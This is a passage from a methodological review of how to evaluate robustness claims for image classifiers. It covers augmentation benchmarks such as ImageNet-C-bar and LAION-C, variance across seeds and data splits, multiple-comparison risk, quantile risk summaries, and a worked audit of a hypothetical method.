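| Stylized-ImageNet | Pictures repainted in artistic styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
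| AugMix | Blends of randomly transformed copies | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | Noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| ANT | Noise trained to cause errors | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | Distortions from an altered image-processing network | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | Both | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

Every method did worse on the new set, by 0.7 to 7.3 points. Ranking them by this loss is misleading because a method with a larger gain can lose more points. Patch Gaussian and the DeepAugment combination both lost 7.3 points, but Patch Gaussian kept about an eighth of its gain while the DeepAugment combination kept more than half. Patch Gaussian ties with AugMix and leads AutoAugment by almost six points on ImageNet-C, but trails both on the new set.

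The new corruptions don't seem to be harder in general. Mintun and colleagues tested five robust models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, and three had lower error on the new set.

However, the remaining gains depend heavily on a few corruptions. Two of the ten corruptions account for 6.5 points of the 9.4-point gain from DeepAugment with AugMix. One of them, blue sample noise, is conceptually similar to impulse noise, and Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that its large measured distance may be a failure of their measure. Without blue sample noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% with default augmentation. DeepAugment with AugMix would still have an error of 49.8%, so some robustness to unfamiliar corruptions seems achievable. The theory doesn't easily explain why Stylized-ImageNet lost two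 thirds of its gain, since its pictures don't obviously resemble any of ImageNet-C's corruptions.

Mintun and colleagues compare ImageNet-C's list of corruptions to a dataset with only 15 examples. Learning from so few examples is likely to cause overfitting, so they recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The extra corruptions supplied with ImageNet-C for validation are too similar to the main ones to serve as that set.

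### Augmentation on real shifts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) tested augmentation on real rather than simulated shifts. Besides the renditions in ImageNet-R, the tests used 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, shopfronts from Google Street View, and clothing photographs that vary in object size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment is hidden. The shopfront classifiers were trained on pictures from the United States, Mexico and Canada. The clothing score is mean average precision, where higher is better.

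| Training | ImageNet-R error (%) | Shopfronts, familiar countries, error (%) | Shopfronts, France, error (%) | Clothing, familiar, score | Clothing, shifted, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| With speckle noise | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 | 78.9 | 55.8 |
| With style transfer | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| With AugMix | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 | 80.4 | 57.3 |
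| With DeepAugment | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 | 79.7 | 56.3 |

DeepAugment cut the error on renditions by six points but raised it by more than two points on French shopfronts. AugMix improved the clothing score by 2.2 points on shifted images and 2.8 on ordinary ones, so these results don't suggest that it reduced sensitivity to the shift. Every type of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on the blurry photographs.

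Hendrycks and colleagues call the transfer to renditions and real blur a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, contrary to the 204-model study's finding of little transfer. Their claim is fair for blur and renditions, but the shopfront and clothing results don't support it for shifts in general. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the two studies disagree because their real test pictures resemble synthetic corruptions to different degrees. This fits the table, since image filters can imitate blur or unusual texture but not French architecture. But Mintun and colleagues didn't measure the distances to real test sets, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

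### Augmentation as protection against attacks

Several papers have also credited augmentation with making networks harder to attack. *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) retested five such methods. MixUp trains on blends of two pictures and their labels, and manifold MixUp does the blending inside the network. CutOut blanks out part of a picture, and CutMix fills that part with a piece of another picture. The fifth method adds pictures from a generative model.

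Earlier papers always combined these methods with classical augmentations such as flips and rotations, and usually tested only one fraction of augmented pictures. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with and without the classical augmentations, at ten fractions from 10% to 100%. The table gives their summary of the trends, relative to a network with no augmentation at all.

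| Method | Robustness, alone | Robustness, with classical | Ordinary accuracy, alone | Effect of the fraction, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | Much worse | Slightly better | Slightly worse | Strong |
| Manifold MixUp | Much worse | Slightly better | Much better | Small |
| CutMix | Much worse | Slightly better | Much better | Strong |
| CutOut | Slightly worse | Much better | Slightly better | Negligible |
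| Generated pictures | About the same | Slightly better | Much worse | Strong |
| Classical only | Much better | | Much better | Small |

Some earlier claims held. All five combinations with classical augmentation improved both robustness and accuracy, and CutMix and manifold MixUp improved accuracy on their own. The claim that the new methods themselves add robustness did not hold, and the assumption that the fraction of data augmented hardly matters held only for CutOut.

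The results in the bottom row look even less favourable, since no combination earned a better robustness rating than classical augmentation alone and four earned a worse one. The new component may therefore have removed some of the robustness that flips and rotations provided. A comparison with an unaugmented network would hide this, so classical augmentation alone is the right baseline for a combined method.

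These networks had no adversarial training, and the attacker could shift each colour value by only 1 instead of the usual 8. The tests also used only one type of attack, a gradient-based one, which can fail when a network hides its gradients. The results therefore don't show whether augmentation helps a serious defence.

Yue, Mou and colleagues (2024) tested augmentation together with adversarial training in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions*. Previous studies on balanced data had found that augmentation reduces overfitting in adversarial training but adds no robustness by itself. Yue and colleagues found that all seven augmentation methods they tried added robustness on a version of CIFAR-10 where a few classes have most of the pictures. With augmentation and a loss adjusted for class sizes, they scored 6.66 points higher under AutoAttack than the previous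 leading method for such data. They attribute the benefit to variety, since contrast was the only one of the 14 transformations in one of these methods that helped on its own. Whether augmentation improves adversarial robustness seems to depend on the balance of the classes and the rest of the training procedure.

### Web-scale training and ImageNet-C

A model pretrained on web images may have seen the test corruptions even if it was trained without augmentation. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2020 with ImageNet-R, a test set of artistic renditions. Pretraining on a billion Instagram images cut one network's error on ImageNet-R from 57.5% to 24.2%, but Instagram is full of such renditions, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the test set was still a distribution shift for that network.

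Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most of ImageNet-C's corruption types are no longer out-of-distribution for web-trained models. They easily found similar noisy, blurred and compressed pictures in the web collection LAION-400M. They also built a replacement benchmark with six highly artificial distortions, such as mosaics made from other pictures and "stickers" that cover the object with small image patches. The Fréchet Inception Distance from LAION is about 70 for the replacement and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

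| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | LAION-C, average | Mosaic | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, pretrained on 30 million pictures | 89.8 | 67.5 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 85.5 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 17.6 |
| ViT-B, pretrained on LAION | 85.4 | 36.4 | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 81.2 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o | | 54.1 | 42.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | | 50.2 | 34.9 | 38.1 |
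| Best human participant | | 55.2 | 58.0 | 35.7 |
| Average human participant | | 47.0 | 50.8 | 29.1 |

The two ViT-B networks are equally accurate on ImageNet, but the one pretrained on LAION scores almost 11 points lower on LAION-C. They also differ in patch size and training recipe, so pretraining data may not explain the whole gap, but web pretraining clearly doesn't guarantee an advantage on distortions that are rare on the web. The best model beats the best person on average. On stickers, it probably uses the visible background, which Li and colleagues regard as a likely shortcut. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current general-purpose models.

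Low accuracy on LAION-C is weak evidence that its pictures are unfamiliar, because the benchmark was also made to be hard. Li and colleagues set the highest intensity so that either people or a ViT-B model could only guess, and at that level the stickers hide about 92% of the object. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by matching difficulty. ImageNet-C also still ranks models much as LAION-C does. Across 40 models, the two rankings have a Kendall correlation of 0.66, so they order about 83% of pairs the same way, ignoring ties.

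Some web-trained models still do poorly on ImageNet-C. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 25.7% for CLIP, ranging from 13.0% under Gaussian noise to 55.0% under changed brightness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) treats the corruptions as attacks and reports that they succeeded 26.5% of the time against a medium-sized EVA-02 model and 15.4% of the time against a large one. Both models had trained on the same two billion images, so differences in exposure to corruptions can't explain the gap. Some failures may not indicate a lack of robustness, though. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out ImageNet-C's highest severity because the object is often no longer visible.

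Familiar corruptions can still help predict real failures. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, ranked pictures by how much probability a classifier gave the correct label under nine synthetic corruptions. They then examined the same pictures rephotographed from a screen or a print. Averaged over 44 classifiers, the riskiest 20% of pictures contained 67% of the failures under mild screen recapture and 45% under mild print recapture, compared with 58% and 36% when pictures were ranked by confidence on the clean versions. This result is a good reason to keep using synthetic corruptions, but it doesn't show that a high score on them measures robustness to unfamiliar ones.

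### When the deployment shift is known

For someone who knows how the data will change, overlap between training and test is an advantage. A factory whose cameras blur moving parts should train its classifier on motion blur. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large network on LAION-C's own distortions, its accuracy on one of them, which redraws the picture in short vertical lines, rose from 51.2% to 93.6%. Accuracy on undistorted pictures fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. (They did this to check that the task was solvable, and ask others not to train on the benchmark.)

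The corruptions have to fit the application. In *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o selected them from a list based on a description of the setting, choosing clouds for satellite pictures and grid distortions for manufacturing. A selection like this is a reasonable start, but the final test should use pictures from the actual cameras, because simulated blur may differ from real blur.

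A paper on augmentation should therefore state whether it claims to improve accuracy under a named corruption or under corruptions that the augmentation's designers didn't anticipate. It can support the broader claim by plotting the gain on each test corruption against that corruption's minimal sample distance from the augmentation. If the gain disappears as the distance grows, the results support only the narrower claim. The corruptions at each distance should be about equally hard for the baseline, as in ImageNet-C-bar.

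The distance is unreliable for some corruptions, so a useful check is to remove the transformations closest to the test and retrain. Mintun and colleagues ran a version of this check with AugMix on CIFAR-10. Training only on the transformations farthest from the benchmark lowered accuracy by about five points, while training only on the nearest raised it by about one. AugMix's score therefore depended on including some transformations that resembled the test, though a few were enough.

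For a web-trained model, finding the closest match among billions of pictures is much harder, and the designers may not have released the training data. New artificial distortions are a practical substitute if the model hasn't trained on them. *Back to Source* (2026) uses LAION-C's distortions to test methods that keep adapting a model while it is in use. A good score there is evidence that the model adapts quickly to the distortions, not that it is robust when it first encounters them.

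## Designing and reporting a comparison

Decisions that researchers make before training largely determine whether a result can support a broad claim or only a narrow one. An author can use the following procedure to plan a comparison, and a reviewer can use it to find what a paper left out.

1. Write the method's assumption as "The test data may differ from the training data in A, but B stays the same".
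2. Choose one test where the assumption holds, one where it fails, and one natural test with data from a new place, time or source. Check that each benchmark can rank methods at all, and write down the gain expected on each test.
3. Give ERM and every rival the same ingredients, such as pretrained weights, labels and number of trials, and declare any difference that remains.
4. Fix the selection rule, the summary and the main comparison before looking at any test results.
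5. Repeat the whole search at least five times, with new data splits, hyperparameter settings and seeds each time.
6. Report the gain over ERM for each shift, with an interval, before averaging anything.
7. Give a verdict. The claim is "supported" if the interval lies above zero on the natural test, "supported under the stated assumption" if it does so only where the assumption holds, and "not shown" if it does so on neither.

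The test where the assumption fails helps explain a gain, though it doesn't affect the verdict. For example, IRM shouldn't beat ERM when colour is equally reliable in all training domains. If it still beats ERM by as much as it does where its assumption holds, the gain must come from something other than the invariance constraint, such as better tuning.

### Why error bars over seeds are too narrow

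Many papers have reported no uncertainty. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) examined 195 papers with model evaluations, published at leading vision and language conferences from 2017 to 2021. Only 26 gave error bars of any kind, and 31 reported statistical significance. Papers that give error bars often vary only the *seed*, the number that starts the random number generator and so determines the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

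The seed alone can change results a lot. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (October 2026), Coakley and Gundersen ran 186 experiments with image classifiers and forecasting models 100 times each, changing only the seed. Here are five of their image results.

| Network and dataset | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Best run minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 93.56 | 0.17 | 1.03 |
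| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 92.05 | 0.61 | 3.19 |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 67.94 | 1.41 | 6.58 |
| ResNet-101, flowers | 81.00 | 1.78 | 9.02 |
| Pretrained ViT-B, flowers | 99.56 | 0.18 | 0.88 |

If someone compared ResNet-56 with itself on CIFAR-100, using three seeds on each side, the two averages would differ by more than one point about 38% of the time. For image classifiers, Coakley and Gundersen found no reliable relation between a model's spread across seeds and its size or average accuracy, so a researcher can't assume that similar networks have the same standard deviation.

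Of the 122 distributions tested for normality, 71 failed. Among the image classifiers, 12 of 28 failed, mostly by a small margin, so ordinary standard errors are a reasonable approximation for them. Among the forecasting models, 59 of 94 failed, and 2.8 of every 100 runs were unusually bad, compared with 1.0 among the image classifiers. A forecasting study with three seeds would have only about an 8% chance of including such a run.

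These experiments kept the data split and the hyperparameters fixed, and the test data came from the training distribution. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured the other sources of variation on five tasks, also without a deliberate distribution shift. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and repeating the hyperparameter search caused about as much as changing the weights.

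Runs that share a data split and a search also share whatever luck came with them, so their errors are correlated. If one run has variance $\sigma^2$ and the average correlation between runs is $\rho$, the variance of the mean of $k$ runs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

The second term doesn't vanish as $k$ grows. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.5 points from seeds, 0.5 from the search and 0.8 from the data split, and that the three are independent. With five seeds but only one split and one search, a paper would report a standard error of 0.5/√5, or 0.22 points. The true standard error is 0.97 points, and even a thousand seeds would only reduce it to 0.94. Running five repeats, each with a new seed, search and split, reduces it to 0.48. Real sources of variation interact, so their variances don't just add. Running both methods on the same splits helps further,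 because some of the variation then affects both and cancels in the difference.

Repeating the search takes a lot of computation. *SWAD* (2021), which introduced the weight-averaging method of that name, puts the full DomainBed search at about 4,142 training runs per algorithm. To save computation, it reused the hyperparameters found on the first data split for the other splits. But if the first search was lucky, every later repeat benefits from the same lucky hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had redrawn everything for each repeat so that method A would not appear to beat method B only because its search "got lucky".

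When researchers can't run several hyperparameter searches, they can run one and still vary everything else. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, 100 complete repeats, each with its own search, took 1,070 hours, while 100 runs based on a single search took 21 hours. If those 100 runs varied only the initial weights, they gave no more information than about two complete repeats. If they also varied the data split and the other random choices, they gave as much information as between two and 100 complete repeats, depending on the task.

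Repeating training runs does not add test domains, however. If a method gains 8 points on sketches and nothing on the other three PACS styles, its mean gain is 2 points and the standard error across styles is also 2. Unlimited training runs would establish the gain on sketches but provide little evidence about a fifth style.

### The best of several equal methods

Comparing many methods at once also makes it more likely that one will beat ERM by luck. Suppose eight rivals are exactly as good as ERM, and each method's mean accuracy has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard error of 0.5 points. The largest of eight standard normal draws is 1.42 on average, so the best rival should beat ERM by an average of 1.42 × 0.5, or about 0.7 points, through luck alone. It would lead by more than one point in 31% of such studies, compared with 8% for a single rival named in advance.

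The lead a method needs over ERM to count as evidence therefore grows with the number of methods compared. At a 5% risk of a false positive, a single method chosen in advance has to beat ERM by about 1.2 points, while the best of eight has to beat it by about 1.7. Both thresholds are lower if the methods share data splits, because their errors then partly cancel. The same calculation applies when designers try eight versions of their own method and publish the one that did best on the test data, although readers usually see only that one.

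*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) includes a table of DomainBed results that compares ERM with eight alternatives. On the camera-trap pictures, the best alternative, Mixup, scores 1.8 points higher than ERM. But ERM's standard error there is also 1.8 points, and those of the alternatives range from 0.3 to 1.1, so this lead is not a good reason to choose Mixup for camera traps.

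Bouthillier and colleagues recommend comparing two methods by counting wins rather than by the difference in their averages. Both methods run on the same data splits, and $P(A>B)$ is the share of splits on which A does better. They call A better if the confidence interval for this share lies above 0.5 and its upper end exceeds 0.75. If the two methods' results vary independently and by the same amount, a share of 0.75 corresponds to an average gain of about one standard deviation of a single run's result.

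In simulations with 50 splits, this rule gave about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of the real improvements. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and missed about 75%. Comparing averages missed about 90%, mainly because the simulation required a lead of two standard deviations, roughly the size of a typical published improvement. The rule is lenient in that an upper end above 0.75 means only that the data don't rule out an improvement of that size. The procedure requires at least five repeats because, if two methods are equally good, one particular method wins three out of three repeats 12.5% of the time and five out of five 3% of the time.

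### Ways of summarizing the results

The mean over datasets is easy to read, but one dataset can dominate it. In the same table, IRM trails ERM by 1.7 points averaged over five datasets. DomainNet alone accounts for 1.4 of those points, and IRM's accuracy there has a standard error of 2.8 points. Ranking the methods on each dataset and averaging the ranks prevents one dataset from dominating in this way, but a lead of 0.1 points then counts as much as a lead of ten. Accuracy on the worst domain is the right measure for someone who has to deploy the model everywhere, but it depends on a single domain, which may be small or badly labelled.

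Eastwood and colleagues propose to look at the whole distribution of a model's *risk*, its average loss in a domain, across many domains. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, includes the same framework in a doctoral thesis. A model generalizes with risk $t$ at level $\alpha$ if its risk is at most $t$ with probability at least $\alpha$ in a randomly drawn domain. The smallest such $t$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the risk:

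$$q_\alpha(f) = \inf\big\{\,t : \Pr_{e}\big[R_e(f) \le t\big] \ge \alpha\,\big\}.$$

*Quantile risk minimization* trains a model to minimize the $\alpha$-quantile of its risk across domains. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 optimizes for the median domain, and setting it to 1 optimizes for the worst case. A hospital group that can tolerate failure at one site in ten would choose 0.9.

The invented results below, for two methods tested at ten hospitals, show how the choice of summary can reverse a ranking.

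| Error (%) | Seven ordinary hospitals, each | Two hard hospitals, each | Last hospital | Mean | 0.9 quantile | Worst | Hospitals won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 12 | 30 | 30 | 17.4 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| Method B | 11 | 20 | 60 | 17.7 | 20 | 60 | 9 |

Method A is better on the mean and in the worst case, while B is better at the 0.9 quantile and at nine of the ten hospitals. A buyer who can test the model at each site before using it might prefer B and leave out the tenth hospital, but one who can't should probably prefer A. An author who chooses the summary after seeing these numbers could declare either method the winner.

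The ranking of methods also depended on the summary used on iWildCam, a camera-trap dataset with 48 test cameras. ERM had a lower mean risk than IRM (1.31 against 1.53) and a lower worst risk (5.25 against 7.46), but IRM had a lower risk at the 0.9 quantile (2.36 against 2.73). Even 48 cameras are too few to estimate that quantile precisely. Its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between the risks of the 39th and 47th cameras in order of risk, and IRM's risk rises steeply over that range. The reversal is therefore weak evidence that IRM is better for nine cameras out of ten, but it is a good reason to report several summaries.

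Eastwood and colleagues' method estimates the quantile from a smoothed curve through the training domains' risks. The version trained for the 0.9 quantile had a lower risk than ERM both at that quantile (1.81 against 2.73) and on average (0.98 against 1.31). On a molecule dataset with 43,793 test domains, a version trained for the 0.99 quantile had a slightly higher mean risk than ERM (0.053 against 0.051) but a much lower worst risk (7.2 against 16.0). These domains contain only 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst risk may reflect a single odd molecule.

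They also suggest that domain generalization had probably been making progress that averages didn't show. Their results don't establish this for DomainBed. They acknowledge that its photographic datasets, with four or six domains each, have too few to compare quantiles. With four randomly drawn domains, there is only a 34% chance that even the worst lies beyond the true 0.9 quantile, and it takes 29 domains to raise that chance to 95%. For PACS, the most informative summary is the list of all four accuracies.

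Quantiles also depend on the assumption that the test domains come from the same population as the domains where the model will later be used. A new kind of shift can make a 0.9 quantile meaningless.

### When retraining costs too much

Nobody can repeat a whole search five times for the largest models. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, June 2026) argues that every substitute saves computation by adding an assumption. It distinguishes four questions: whether an estimate is reliable (statistical validity), whether it reflects cause and effect (internal validity), whether it carries over to the intended model (external validity), and whether the experiment measured the intended thing (construct validity). The table applies these questions to robustness research.

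| Substitute | Example | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models | Testing an augmentation on a small network | The gain may disappear at full size |
| A cheaper change | Adding the augmentation during fine-tuning instead of pretraining | The experiment measures a different effect |
| Published models | Comparing public models trained with and without the method | Other differences between the models may cause the gain |
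| Comparisons within one run | Blurring the training pictures of half the classes, then comparing the halves on blurred test pictures | All classes share the same weights, so the blur affects both halves |

Small models are often the best option because researchers can run controlled experiments on them and repeat them. König and colleagues cite a case where developers accurately predicted the performance of a language model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But they also cite cases where predictions failed once the training data changed, and most of the successes concern pretraining loss, not accuracy under shift. Small models alone can't show that a result will carry over to a larger size. If an augmentation gains 4 points at ten million parameters, 3 at a hundred million and 2 at a billion, a reader should expect little from it at a hundred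 billion. Researchers should train at least one larger pair of models, with and without the method, and limit their claims to the range of sizes they tested.

Shortening the training can make results vary more between seeds, so a comparison of short runs needs many more repeats. In one of Coakley and Gundersen's experiments, a small network's best and worst seeds were 11.0 points apart after 10 passes through the data and 1.2 points apart after 200.

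The main danger in comparing published models is a *confounder*, something that influences both the choice of method and the result. Newer models often combine a new architecture with better training data, so it's unclear which of the two raised their accuracy. Adjusting for training data requires knowing what data were used, which many developers don't publish.

Researchers who can afford only one full-size run of each method can still estimate the error that comes from a limited test set. For a model with 80% accuracy on 2,000 pictures, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points. The resulting interval describes only the particular networks trained, and another run of the same method could fall well outside it.

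### Auditing one claim

Suppose a paper introduces method M, which penalizes reliance on backgrounds, and claims that it "improves robustness to distribution shift". On animal pictures from new camera locations, M gets 71.0% and ERM gets 69.0%, each with an error bar of 0.3 points over three seeds. The lead is almost five standard errors of the difference, which looks decisive.

The auditor first examines the assumption behind M. M compares two training domains, on the assumption that a background whose reliability varies between them may mislead at test time, while the animal's appearance stays a reliable guide. The training data contain the variation that M requires, since backgrounds match the species in 90% of pictures in one domain and 80% in the other.

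The comparison favors M because it uses the best of 40 hyperparameter settings for M but only the default setting for ERM. When ERM also gets 40 settings, it reaches 69.8%, and M's lead falls to 1.2 points.

According to an appendix, M was the best of eight versions that the authors compared on the test locations. Repeating the search with new splits gives each mean a standard error of about 0.5 points, not 0.3. Because the best of eight equally good versions can lead by chance, M's lead would have to be about 1.7 points to be convincing, and it is only 1.2.

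The paper gives no selection rule, so the auditor has both methods choose their settings on a validation set in which background and species are unrelated. This requires background labels, which the auditor declares as an ingredient. The auditor then keeps the published version of M, chooses new locations for the natural test, and repeats the whole comparison five times on three tests. For the test where the assumption fails, both methods train on domains in which the background is equally reliable.

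| Test | Expected gain | Gain over ERM in five repeats (points) | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumption holds: backgrounds reversed | Large | 9.2, 6.8, 8.5, 7.1, 8.4 | 8.0 | 6.7 to 9.3 |
| Assumption fails: equally reliable in training, then reversed | None | 0.9, −0.6, 0.4, −0.9, 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 to 1.1 |
| Natural: new camera locations | Small | 1.1, −0.4, 0.9, −0.2, 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 to 1.4 |

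The 8-point gain is far too large to come from picking the luckiest of eight versions. It also disappears when the training data no longer show that the background is unreliable, so M seems to work for the reason its designers gave. On new locations, the lead fell from 1.2 points to 0.5. Luck adds about 0.7 points to the best of eight equal versions, so it could account for the fall, though the different locations and selection rule may also have contributed.

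The verdict is "supported under the stated assumption". M is a good choice for someone who expects backgrounds to become misleading and has training domains in which the reliability of backgrounds varies. Its advantage at ordinary new locations remains unproven. If eleven repeats gave the same average and spread, the interval for the natural test would lie just above zero and the verdict would change to "supported". Even then, a gain of half a point in accuracy might not justify the work of labelling backgrounds.
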